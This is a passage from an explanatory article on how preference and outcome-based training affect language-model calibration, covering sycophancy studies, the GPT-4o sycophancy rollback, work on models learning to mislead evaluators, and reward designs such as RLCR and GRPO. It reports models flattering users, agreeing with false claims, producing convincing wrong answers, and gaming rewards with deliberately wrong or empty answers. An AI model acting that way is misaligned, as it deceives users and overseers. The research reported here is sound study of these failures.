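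This comparison can't show which part of post-training made calibration worse. Finished models have also been trained to imitate example answers, and many have had outcome-based training, which can itself produce overconfidence when it rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower comparison between three versions of Mistral 7B: the pre-trained model, the same model after it had learned to imitate example answers, and that second version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. Imitation uses the same logarithmic penalty as pre-training, which is a proper scoring rule, and DPO doesn't, so this is the result one would expect if losing a proper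 scoring rule is what harms calibration.

### Do reward models favour confidence?

In the merger example, the overconfident answer led because raters liked it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models have this bias. They took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test set and randomly attached high confidence scores (7 to 10 out of 10) or low ones (0 to 3). When a reward model compared two copies of the same answer, it consistently rated the copy with the high score above the one with the low score, for worse answers as well as better ones. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the reward model picked the worse answer far more often than it did without the scores.

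A likely reason is that reward model training data rarely contain explicit confidence scores. The reward model therefore had few if any examples of raters penalizing a wrong answer marked "Confidence: 9", and it probably carried over a general tendency to score confident-sounding answers higher.

Models trained on such rewards did state high confidence more often. On a set of common-sense questions, models trained only to imitate example answers gave confidence ratings across the scale, while those trained on preferences gave ratings mostly near the top.

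Leng and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as harming calibration, but their own results are mixed. On school maths problems, with the model reasoning before it answered, a Llama model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 44 points to 26 after RLHF, while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. A model that is nearly always certain becomes better calibrated whenever it gets more questions right, even if it has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. Detecting this requires a measure of discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 51% of the time before RLHF and 52% after, compared with 50% by chance.

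### Agreement as a route to approval

Raters can also reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, one assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are old, but the paper also investigated the cause of the sycophancy, and that work is less dated.

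"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's preference datasets for 23 features, and estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature shifted the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

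A second experiment shows that agreeable replies win more often when the user's mistake is harder to check. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to a user who believed one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

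The researchers then had a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used a reward model to select the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An idealized reward model that always ranked truthful replies above sycophantic ones reduced this to about 25%. Both selected from the same replies, so the difference came entirely from how well each reward model identified truthful ones.

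None of this means that people generally want flattery. Agreeing with someone who is right is simply correct, and older measures of sycophancy often failed to allow for that. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers from three preference datasets for how far they agreed with the user, and also recorded whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones, but often only slightly:

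| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining themselves as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing two models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too strong to say that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it.

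Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a good case against the simple story, but a slight preference for agreeable answers can still matter. Leaving ties aside, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. In the merger example, a 56% majority was enough to produce the favored behavior 92% of the time. The two cases aren't equivalent, because agreeable answers may have won for other reasons, and the researchers didn't train a model on these datasets to find out. The averages also hide cases where the bias was larger. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, preferred answers in Chatbot Arena were 23 points more agreeable. In Community Alignment they were 2 points less agreeable, so the choice of raters and instructions can remove the bias or even reverse it.

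Developers also use AI models in place of human raters, and the wording of their instructions can lead these models to reward approval too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention agreement, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then chose 20 values likely to cause this problem. For each, they trained one small Llama model on criteria that promoted the value and another on criteria that promoted its opposite. For all 20 values, the model trained to promote the value agreed inappropriately more often. The average gap was modest, 39.9% against 36.9%, but it was still growing when training stopped. With 20 values chosen at random, promoting the value increased inappropriate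 agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

Across 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, the rate of agreeing when they shouldn't ranged from 0.2% to 48% on messages designed to elicit it. Preference-based training is standard for such models, so it evidently doesn't make sycophancy inevitable. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. Models also wrongly agreed more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) than with those who seemed open to it (14%).

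### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented case of approval misleading a developer is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

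OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

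The update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went with the users' verdict. The user trial couldn't have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured approval, which the new signal also rewarded. The testers' doubts were the only independent evidence on this. OpenAI was in much the same position as the employer who judges her hiring by how well her hires do after she has helped them.

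OpenAI conceded in an earlier post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, that "we focused too much on short-term feedback." A user presses thumbs-up at the end of a pleasant conversation, before finding out whether the advice was any good. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let it block a release, even when user trials look good.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

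A model rewarded for seeming right could get better at seeming right without being right more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage several thousand words long, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, people approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the task and the reward model, but its correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that people accepted as correct rose from 30% to 48%. For wrong answers about the passage, that share rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

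The programming reward shows how partial checking can go wrong. Wen and colleagues noticed that people tested a program with only two or three simple cases, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which had 34 tests on average. The trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed on harder ones.

This result became a standard citation for the dangers of RLHF, but the evidence for it is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. Training on human feedback still creates an incentive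 to mislead people, which they do not dispute, but it is unclear how strongly models respond to that incentive in ordinary training, and the 2024 figures are too doubtful to rely on.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct instead of on imitated approval. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This fits the worked example, in which raters who can check answers train the model to give correct ones. But the result comes from the same set of experiments, so the same caution applies.

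### Overconfidence is not sycophancy

Overconfidence and sycophancy are different faults, though both can win approval. An overconfident model gives a merger a 95% chance of going through whoever asks, while a sycophantic one gives 95% to a shareholder who hopes it will and 45% to an employee who fears it will. The sycophantic model may still give a calibrated 70% to someone who expresses no view.

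Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found overconfidence that sycophancy can't explain. They showed models a question with an answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. A sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer. The six open models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the measure of confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points. When the open models rated all four options of a question as if each were their own answer, their confidence added up to between 198% and 315%, although only one option could be right. Presenting the answers as the user's lowered the total to between 135% and 243%, improving calibration without retraining.

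*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, April 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic and then measured its calibration. The training rewarded the model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, penalized it for contradicting them, and added a bonus for language that sounded certain. Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 exam questions, the trained model's ECE was 10.3 points, against 9.7 for the original model. If the training had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 38% of the time.

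The training was short, and the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training began, so stronger training might have had a larger effect. The exam questions also didn't indicate what a user believed, so a model could pass this test and still give in to a user who expresses an opinion.

### How much of the loss can be repaired?

Relabelling can recover much of the lost calibration, as it could for Cleo's exaggerated rain forecasts, as long as the model still gives higher probabilities to the answers that are more often right. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. For a yes-or-no question, dividing by 3.5 turns 95% into 70%. Temperature scaling uses the same constant for every answer, so it can't change which answers get higher probabilities. Sahoo fitted a more flexible form of relabelling on 200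 questions, which cut the sycophantic model's ECE from 10.7 points to 4.2 on the remaining 800.

Further training can do better. Xiao and colleagues took four models that had become overconfident after preference-based training and fine-tuned them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. This greatly reduced the models' confidence in wrong answers and slightly increased it in right ones. The table gives the range of ECE across the four models, in percentage points:

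| Test questions | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training questions | 14.2 to 20.1 | 6.0 to 11.3 | 2.4 to 6.5 |
| A different exam | 8.5 to 13.3 | 2.2 to 11.6 | 2.3 to 6.9 |

The fine-tuned models were also slightly more accurate than the originals and did about as well in tests of which answers people would prefer. So a model can regain its calibration without losing what it gained from preference-based training. When Xiao and colleagues trained the models harder for accuracy, one went from 62% to 83% correct on questions from the familiar sources, but it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 9.0 points compared with 2.4 under the gentler method.

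Leng and colleagues tried to prevent the damage instead, by changing the reward. In one version, the training program scores an answer without its stated confidence and compares the score with a running average. High confidence raises the reward if the score is above the average and lowers it if the score is below. On the common-sense questions, this reduced a Llama model's ECE from 17 points under ordinary RLHF to 5, with no loss of accuracy. But discrimination hardly changed, and under either method a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one 58% of the time. The model had learned to express less confidence overall, but not to identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

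The relabelling and the fine-tuning both need questions with known answers, and Xiao and colleagues' "different exam" was another multiple-choice science test. Leng and colleagues' method needs no answer key because it ties confidence to the reward model's score for each answer. On common-sense questions, that score tracks the truth fairly well. On the merger, it reflects what raters thought of the answer before anyone knew the outcome, so a model trained this way would learn to be most confident in the forecasts that raters liked best.

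## When does training on outcomes produce calibrated probabilities?

In outcome-based training, a forecast that a merger will go through earns a reward if the merger goes through, and a confident tone doesn't increase that reward. This removes the main cause of overconfidence in the last section's example. But the usual reward also doesn't depend on whether the model's stated confidence was justified, so the training doesn't automatically produce calibrated probabilities.

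### A reward that ignores confidence

Most outcome-based training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model predicts that a merger will go through, and the true probability is p. Its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Stated confidence doesn't appear in this formula. If p is 70%, the model's average reward is 0.7 whether its stated confidence is 70% or 99%. A model that starts out overconfident can therefore remain overconfident however much accurate feedback it receives.

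Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Afterwards the model answered 63% of the questions correctly, and its ECE was 37 points, the same as if it had given 100% confidence every time. Its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. On a set of common-sense questions, the same model looked well calibrated only because it happened to get about 90% right while giving its usual 85% to 100% confidence.

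A right-or-wrong reward also never favors answering "I don't know" over guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it scores about 0.003 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

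They argue that public tests encourage models to keep guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained invented facts. Developers who compete on these tests therefore have good reason to build models that guess. The proofs and this survey of benchmarks show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. The researchers repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

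Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and announce the penalty in advance. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, the penalty is 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects to gain 0.2 by answering, and one with a 70% chance expects to lose 0.2.

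A model that has to state probabilities needs a reward that depends on the probability it states, because a single abstention threshold teaches it only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with the equivalent of a 50% threshold, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told the model not to abstain and asked for its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 31 points, little better than the 37 points of a model trained with the ordinary reward.

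### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Suppose an event has a true probability p and a model states c. If the event happens, the Brier score is (1 − c)², and if it doesn't, the score is c². The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends only on the event, so the model can't change it. The term (c − p)² is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the model states the true probability. Any other answer raises the expected score by the square of its error.

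The log score, the usual penalty in pre-training, has the same property. It is −ln c if the event happens and −ln(1 − c) if it doesn't. The slope of its expected value is −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = p. The curve bends upwards, so this is the minimum.

Not every sensible-looking score works. An obvious alternative is the plain gap between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring. The table compares it with the two proper scores when the true probability is 70%:

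| Stated probability | Right-or-wrong reward (higher is better) | Plain gap (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

A developer who used the plain gap would be training the model to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

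Neither proper score requires anyone to know the true probability. Each record shows only whether a merger went through, but if about 70% of similar mergers do, a model that assigns each one a 70% probability gets a better average score over many mergers than one that assigns 95%. The recorded outcomes are therefore enough to train a model.

The two proper scores, Brier and log, penalize confident mistakes differently. If a model gives 99.9% to something that doesn't happen, its Brier score is just under the maximum of 1. Its log score is 6.9, and would keep growing without limit as the stated probability got closer to 100%. This difference matters once the model also chooses which answer to give.

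### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A weather forecaster can't choose an easier question, but a language model that rates its own answers can, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. If the model leaves the answer blank and states 0% confidence, its Brier score is perfect. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were both zero.

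Their main method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the two rewards together. The model earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. The result depends on the weight of the confidence term and on which proper score supplies it. Here is the expected reward for an honest model under four versions:

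| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and twice the Brier score | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the last version, a model scores better by deliberately giving a wrong answer when its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The threshold is 50% when the Brier score has twice its normal weight. At normal weight, a deliberately wrong answer never scores better.

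Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models find these loopholes. They trained three small models with a range of rewards on mathematics and on HotpotQA. The table gives one model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
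|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The losses were proportionally largest on hard questions, where a deliberate wrong answer is most advantageous. Some models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one mathematics dataset, both of the flawed combined rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on another they did little harm. Damani and colleagues had also trained a model on correctness and the log score, and it kept most of its accuracy on HotpotQA. So the arithmetic shows which rewards a model could exploit, but not whether it will do so in a particular training run.

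Tan and colleagues also proved that averaging Kalai and colleagues' exam over many thresholds produces a safe reward. A model that states 80% confidence is treated as answering at every threshold below 80% and abstaining at every higher one. With weight 2(1 − t) on each threshold t, the average equals the RLCR reward, so penalizing wrong guesses across thresholds in this way is equivalent to using a proper score.

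RLCR worked well on questions like those in training. On HotpotQA it reduced ECE from 37 points to 3, with accuracy about the same (62% against 63%). On mathematics it reduced ECE from 26 points to 10, with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model also stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% under the ordinary reward, so RLCR did more than lower confidence across the board.

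The model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA was less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Its average ECE across six other datasets was 21 points, which is still a large error but lower than the 46 points under the ordinary reward and the 40 points before any of this training. When the model gave several conflicting answers to one unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

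Damani and colleagues also achieved some of the improvement without changing the reward, by training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. This brought ECE down to 7 points on HotpotQA. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's ECE and discriminated better between right and wrong answers. RLCR had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions after training on HotpotQA, and it needs only one model.

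Rewards with the same ideal answer can still teach models different tendencies to overstate or understate their confidence, because real training stops before the model reaches the ideal. Some proper scores penalize overstatement more than understatement, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by how strictly they treat overconfidence. Models trained on stricter rewards were mostly less overconfident, and those rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident. A developer who considers overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence can choose a score that penalizes it more.

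### How a training algorithm can distort a proper score

A proper score produces honest probabilities only if the algorithm trains the model to maximize expected reward. One of the most popular algorithms, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't always do this. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 32. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

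Subtracting the average is harmless, since it only compares answers with each other. The division is meant to keep the size of the training signal steady across questions. But in forecasting, every answer in a group is scored against the same outcome, and the division removes the difference in size between a small gain and a large loss.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model says 70% in half of its answers and 90% in the other half. The reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better:

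| | If the event happens (70% of the time) | If it doesn't (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Result for 90% after subtracting the group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Result for 90% after also dividing by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, training correctly makes forecasts of 90% less common, because they score slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. The division turns each better score into +1 and each worse score into −1. The better scores are more frequent, so training makes the overconfident forecast more common.

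Bereket and Leskovec (2025) discovered this effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They began with an artificial task whose questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own probability of a yes. A very simple model trained with GRPO learned to answer 99%, the highest number available, for every category with a probability above one half, and 1%, the lowest, for every category below it. Its ECE was 24 points, compared with 0.2 points when GRPO's division was removed.

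They then trained Qwen3-4B on real experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of individual genes. The model had to estimate the probability that interfering with a given gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in the cell. Biological experiments are noisy, so even a perfect forecaster would be uncertain. The reward was the log score, and the test covered genes that the model hadn't seen in training:

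| Training algorithm | ECE | Chance that a positive case gets the higher probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 69% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 72% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 72% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 72% | 67% |

RLOO and PPO, two other common algorithms, do not divide by the group's spread. Accuracy is nearly the same in every row because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The comparison may exaggerate what would happen in practice. The GRPO model's score on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec continued training to see where it would end up. A developer watching that score might have stopped sooner.

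Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out what the division does to forecasts with any number of possible outcomes. Let q be an outcome's true probability given what the model knows, and let s be the spread of the model's rewards when that outcome occurs. With large groups, training no longer steers the model toward q. It steers toward

target for an outcome = (q/s for that outcome) ÷ (the sum of q/s over all outcomes).

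The published formula also adds a tiny constant to each spread to avoid dividing by zero. If an event has a true probability of 70%, and the spread is 0.1 if it happens and 0.3 if it doesn't, then q/s is 0.7/0.1 = 7 for the event and 0.3/0.3 = 1 for its absence. The target is therefore 7/(7 + 1) = 87.5%.

If the spreads are equal, the target is correct. They usually aren't equal, and they change as the model does. When a model's forecasts cluster closely around some value c, the spread of its Brier rewards is roughly proportional to 1 − c if the event happens and to c if it doesn't. Substituting these into the formula gives a simple rule: the odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. For a true probability of 70%, the targets are:

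| Current forecasts cluster around | Training steers toward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 84% | 93% |
| 93% | 97% |

A model that has learned the right answer doesn't stay there, because the target then moves to 84%. This explains why the forecasts in the artificial task ended up at the extremes. The same rule holds approximately for the log score. Ye and colleagues point out that with three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

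The formula describes forecasts made from fixed information, while their system also searches for evidence. Even so, the division made the system's forecasts worse, though the system still picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before. The remedy is to leave out the division, as Damani and colleagues also did.

The distortion complicates comparisons between rewards. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model to rate answers it had already written. Rewarding the model with the Brier score reduced ECE from 42 points to 16 on general knowledge questions but left it at 33 on unfamiliar mathematics. A different method did better, with ECEs of 7 and 3 points respectively. It measures how much the model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly, uses questions with known answers to convert that variation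 into a probability of error, and trains the model to state that probability.

This may be evidence against dividing rewards by their spread rather than against the Brier score. Jenane and colleagues describe GRPO as using normalized rewards. With the Brier score, the spread of rewards depends on whether the answer was right, which causes the distortion. With a probability fixed in advance, the spread doesn't depend on the outcome, so dividing by it can't favour overconfidence in this way. Jenane and colleagues didn't test the Brier score without the division, which would show whether the division is responsible.

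### Why mathematics training can make a model surer

Mathematics is about as kind as a learning environment gets, yet models trained on it still become overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward. On a hard competition exam, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%. Among groups of answers where confidence was too high, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 31 to 36 points.

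These figures come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The results were different for the confidence it stated when asked. Averaged over five tests, overconfidence in its statements fell from 43 points to 36 after training, mainly because the model got more math problems right. But it became less able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 53% of the time, down from 61%.

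Ma and colleagues trace the rising confidence to the reward. A model maximizes a right-or-wrong reward on a problem by putting all its probability on correct solutions, and the reward doesn't discourage it from settling on a single one. Their proof concludes that the model must settle on one, which is too strong, since a model that alternates between two correct solutions gets the same reward. Either way, certainty is appropriate on problems the model has mastered, but the model is overconfident when it carries the same certainty over to problems it hasn't.

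Ma and colleagues also argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. In an overconfident model, the changes that make correct solutions more likely also tend to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. This is compatible with the proof that RLCR rewards both, because that proof concerns the best model that training could reach, not the steps along the way.

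Their fix is to keep the two lessons apart. The model writes its solution and then its confidence. The training algorithm uses correctness to adjust only the words of the solution, and a separate reward to adjust only the confidence figure. A deliberate wrong answer no longer pays, because the confidence reward has no influence on the solution. Averaged over the five mathematics tests, the results were:

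| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The GRPO accuracy in this table comes from runs in which the model also had to state its confidence. Without that request, accuracy was 60.4%. Compared with that figure, separate rewards did not lower accuracy, while RLCR lowered it by about four points. Damani and colleagues found almost no such loss, as did Tan and colleagues in most of their tests, so the loss probably depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

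The separate confidence reward has weaker support in theory than in its results. It penalizes the absolute difference between stated confidence and a target, which combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight answers to the problem that were right. If six of the eight are right and the two parts count equally, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones then minimizes the average difference by always stating 87.5% confidence, although only 75% of its answers are right. Ma and colleagues' proof of calibration assumes a strictly proper score, and the absolute difference isn't one. Using only the share of right answers as the target would avoid this problem, but that version was less well calibrated in their tests, with an ECE of 0.209.

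The share of right answers is also useful because the average of eight outcomes is a much less noisy estimate of a probability than a single outcome. A developer can get eight attempts at a mathematics problem in minutes, but a merger has only one outcome.

### The probability of the recorded outcome

A proper scoring rule applies only to the forecasts a model makes during training. If all the training questions are neutrally worded, the score never penalizes the model for telling a hopeful shareholder that a merger is 95% likely when its honest estimate is 70%. Including questions from hopeful shareholders in training discourages this, because the inflated forecast worsens the Brier score by about 0.06 on average.

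The score also rewards a model for stating the probability of whatever outcome the developers record, even when that record is wrong. Suppose a checking program marks one in ten correct answers as wrong because of their formatting. A model that is certain of its answer then scores best by stating 90%, the chance that the program will accept it. Tan and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their method. To reduce checking errors, Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers.

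Calibration also depends on how common each outcome is in the training data. Strong effects were naturally rare in the gene experiments, but Bereket and Leskovec balanced their data so that half of the cases were positive. They did this for simplicity, and it doesn't affect their comparison of algorithms. But a biologist who used the model on ordinary experiments would get probabilities that were much too high. If one experiment in 20 shows a strong effect, a case with a 70% chance of being positive in the balanced data has only about an 11% chance in the laboratory. Anyone who knows both rates can easily correct for this.

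Often nobody can make such a correction, because the records leave out the cases that would reveal the error, or because the treatment a patient received changed the recorded outcome. Suppose a model is trained on the records of the investor who saw only surviving companies. Even with a proper score and an undistorted algorithm, it would learn to forecast 75%, as she did, although only 30% of new companies will ever be profitable.

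## How can a model be trained on events that take months to resolve?

Training with a proper score needs thousands of outcomes, but a merger announced in January may not close until July. Developers can avoid the wait by using past mergers whose outcomes the model doesn't know. A language model's knowledge ends at roughly the date of its last training text, so the developer picks a merger that resolved after that date, shows the model only what newspapers had published by some day before the outcome, asks for a probability, and scores the answer at once against the known result.

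Researchers have long tested forecasting methods on past data in this way, a practice called backtesting. Training on past data is riskier, because a model can learn to exploit any flaw in the setup that raises its reward.

### From a news article to a reward

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* to build a forecasting model, OpenForecaster. In one of their examples, a language model reads a Guardian report of July 17, 2025, that Ukraine's parliament had confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister. It then writes a question asking who parliament will confirm as the new prime minister by July 17. A second model checks that the article settles the question and removes any wording that gives the answer away. This example is later than the training data, but the training questions went through the same steps.

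A search program then retrieves up to five relevant passages from a stored news archive, all published at least a month before the answer was known. The forecasting model reads the question and the passages, reasons in writing, and gives one name with a probability that it is right. Another model checks whether the name matches the correct answer. If the stated probability is q, a right answer scores 2 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q².

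The model attempts each question eight times, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the average. Suppose the attempts come out like this:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward | Compared with the average of 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svyrydenko, 30% | 2 | 1.51 | +1.28 |
| Someone else, 20% | 3 | −0.04 | −0.27 |
| Someone else, 60% | 3 | −0.36 | −0.59 |

Training makes the first kind of answer more likely and the other two less likely, with the largest reduction for the confident mistake.

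This reward is the RLCR reward from the last section plus one extra point for a right answer. The extra point matters because the model's best guess is often unlikely to be right. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving it with 5% confidence earns an average of 0.0025 under RLCR, barely more than the zero the model would get for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The extra point raises this to 0.0525. When Chandak and colleagues trained the model with the RLCR reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the extra point reduced this to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earns the most on average by stating its confidence honestly.

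### Four systems and their results

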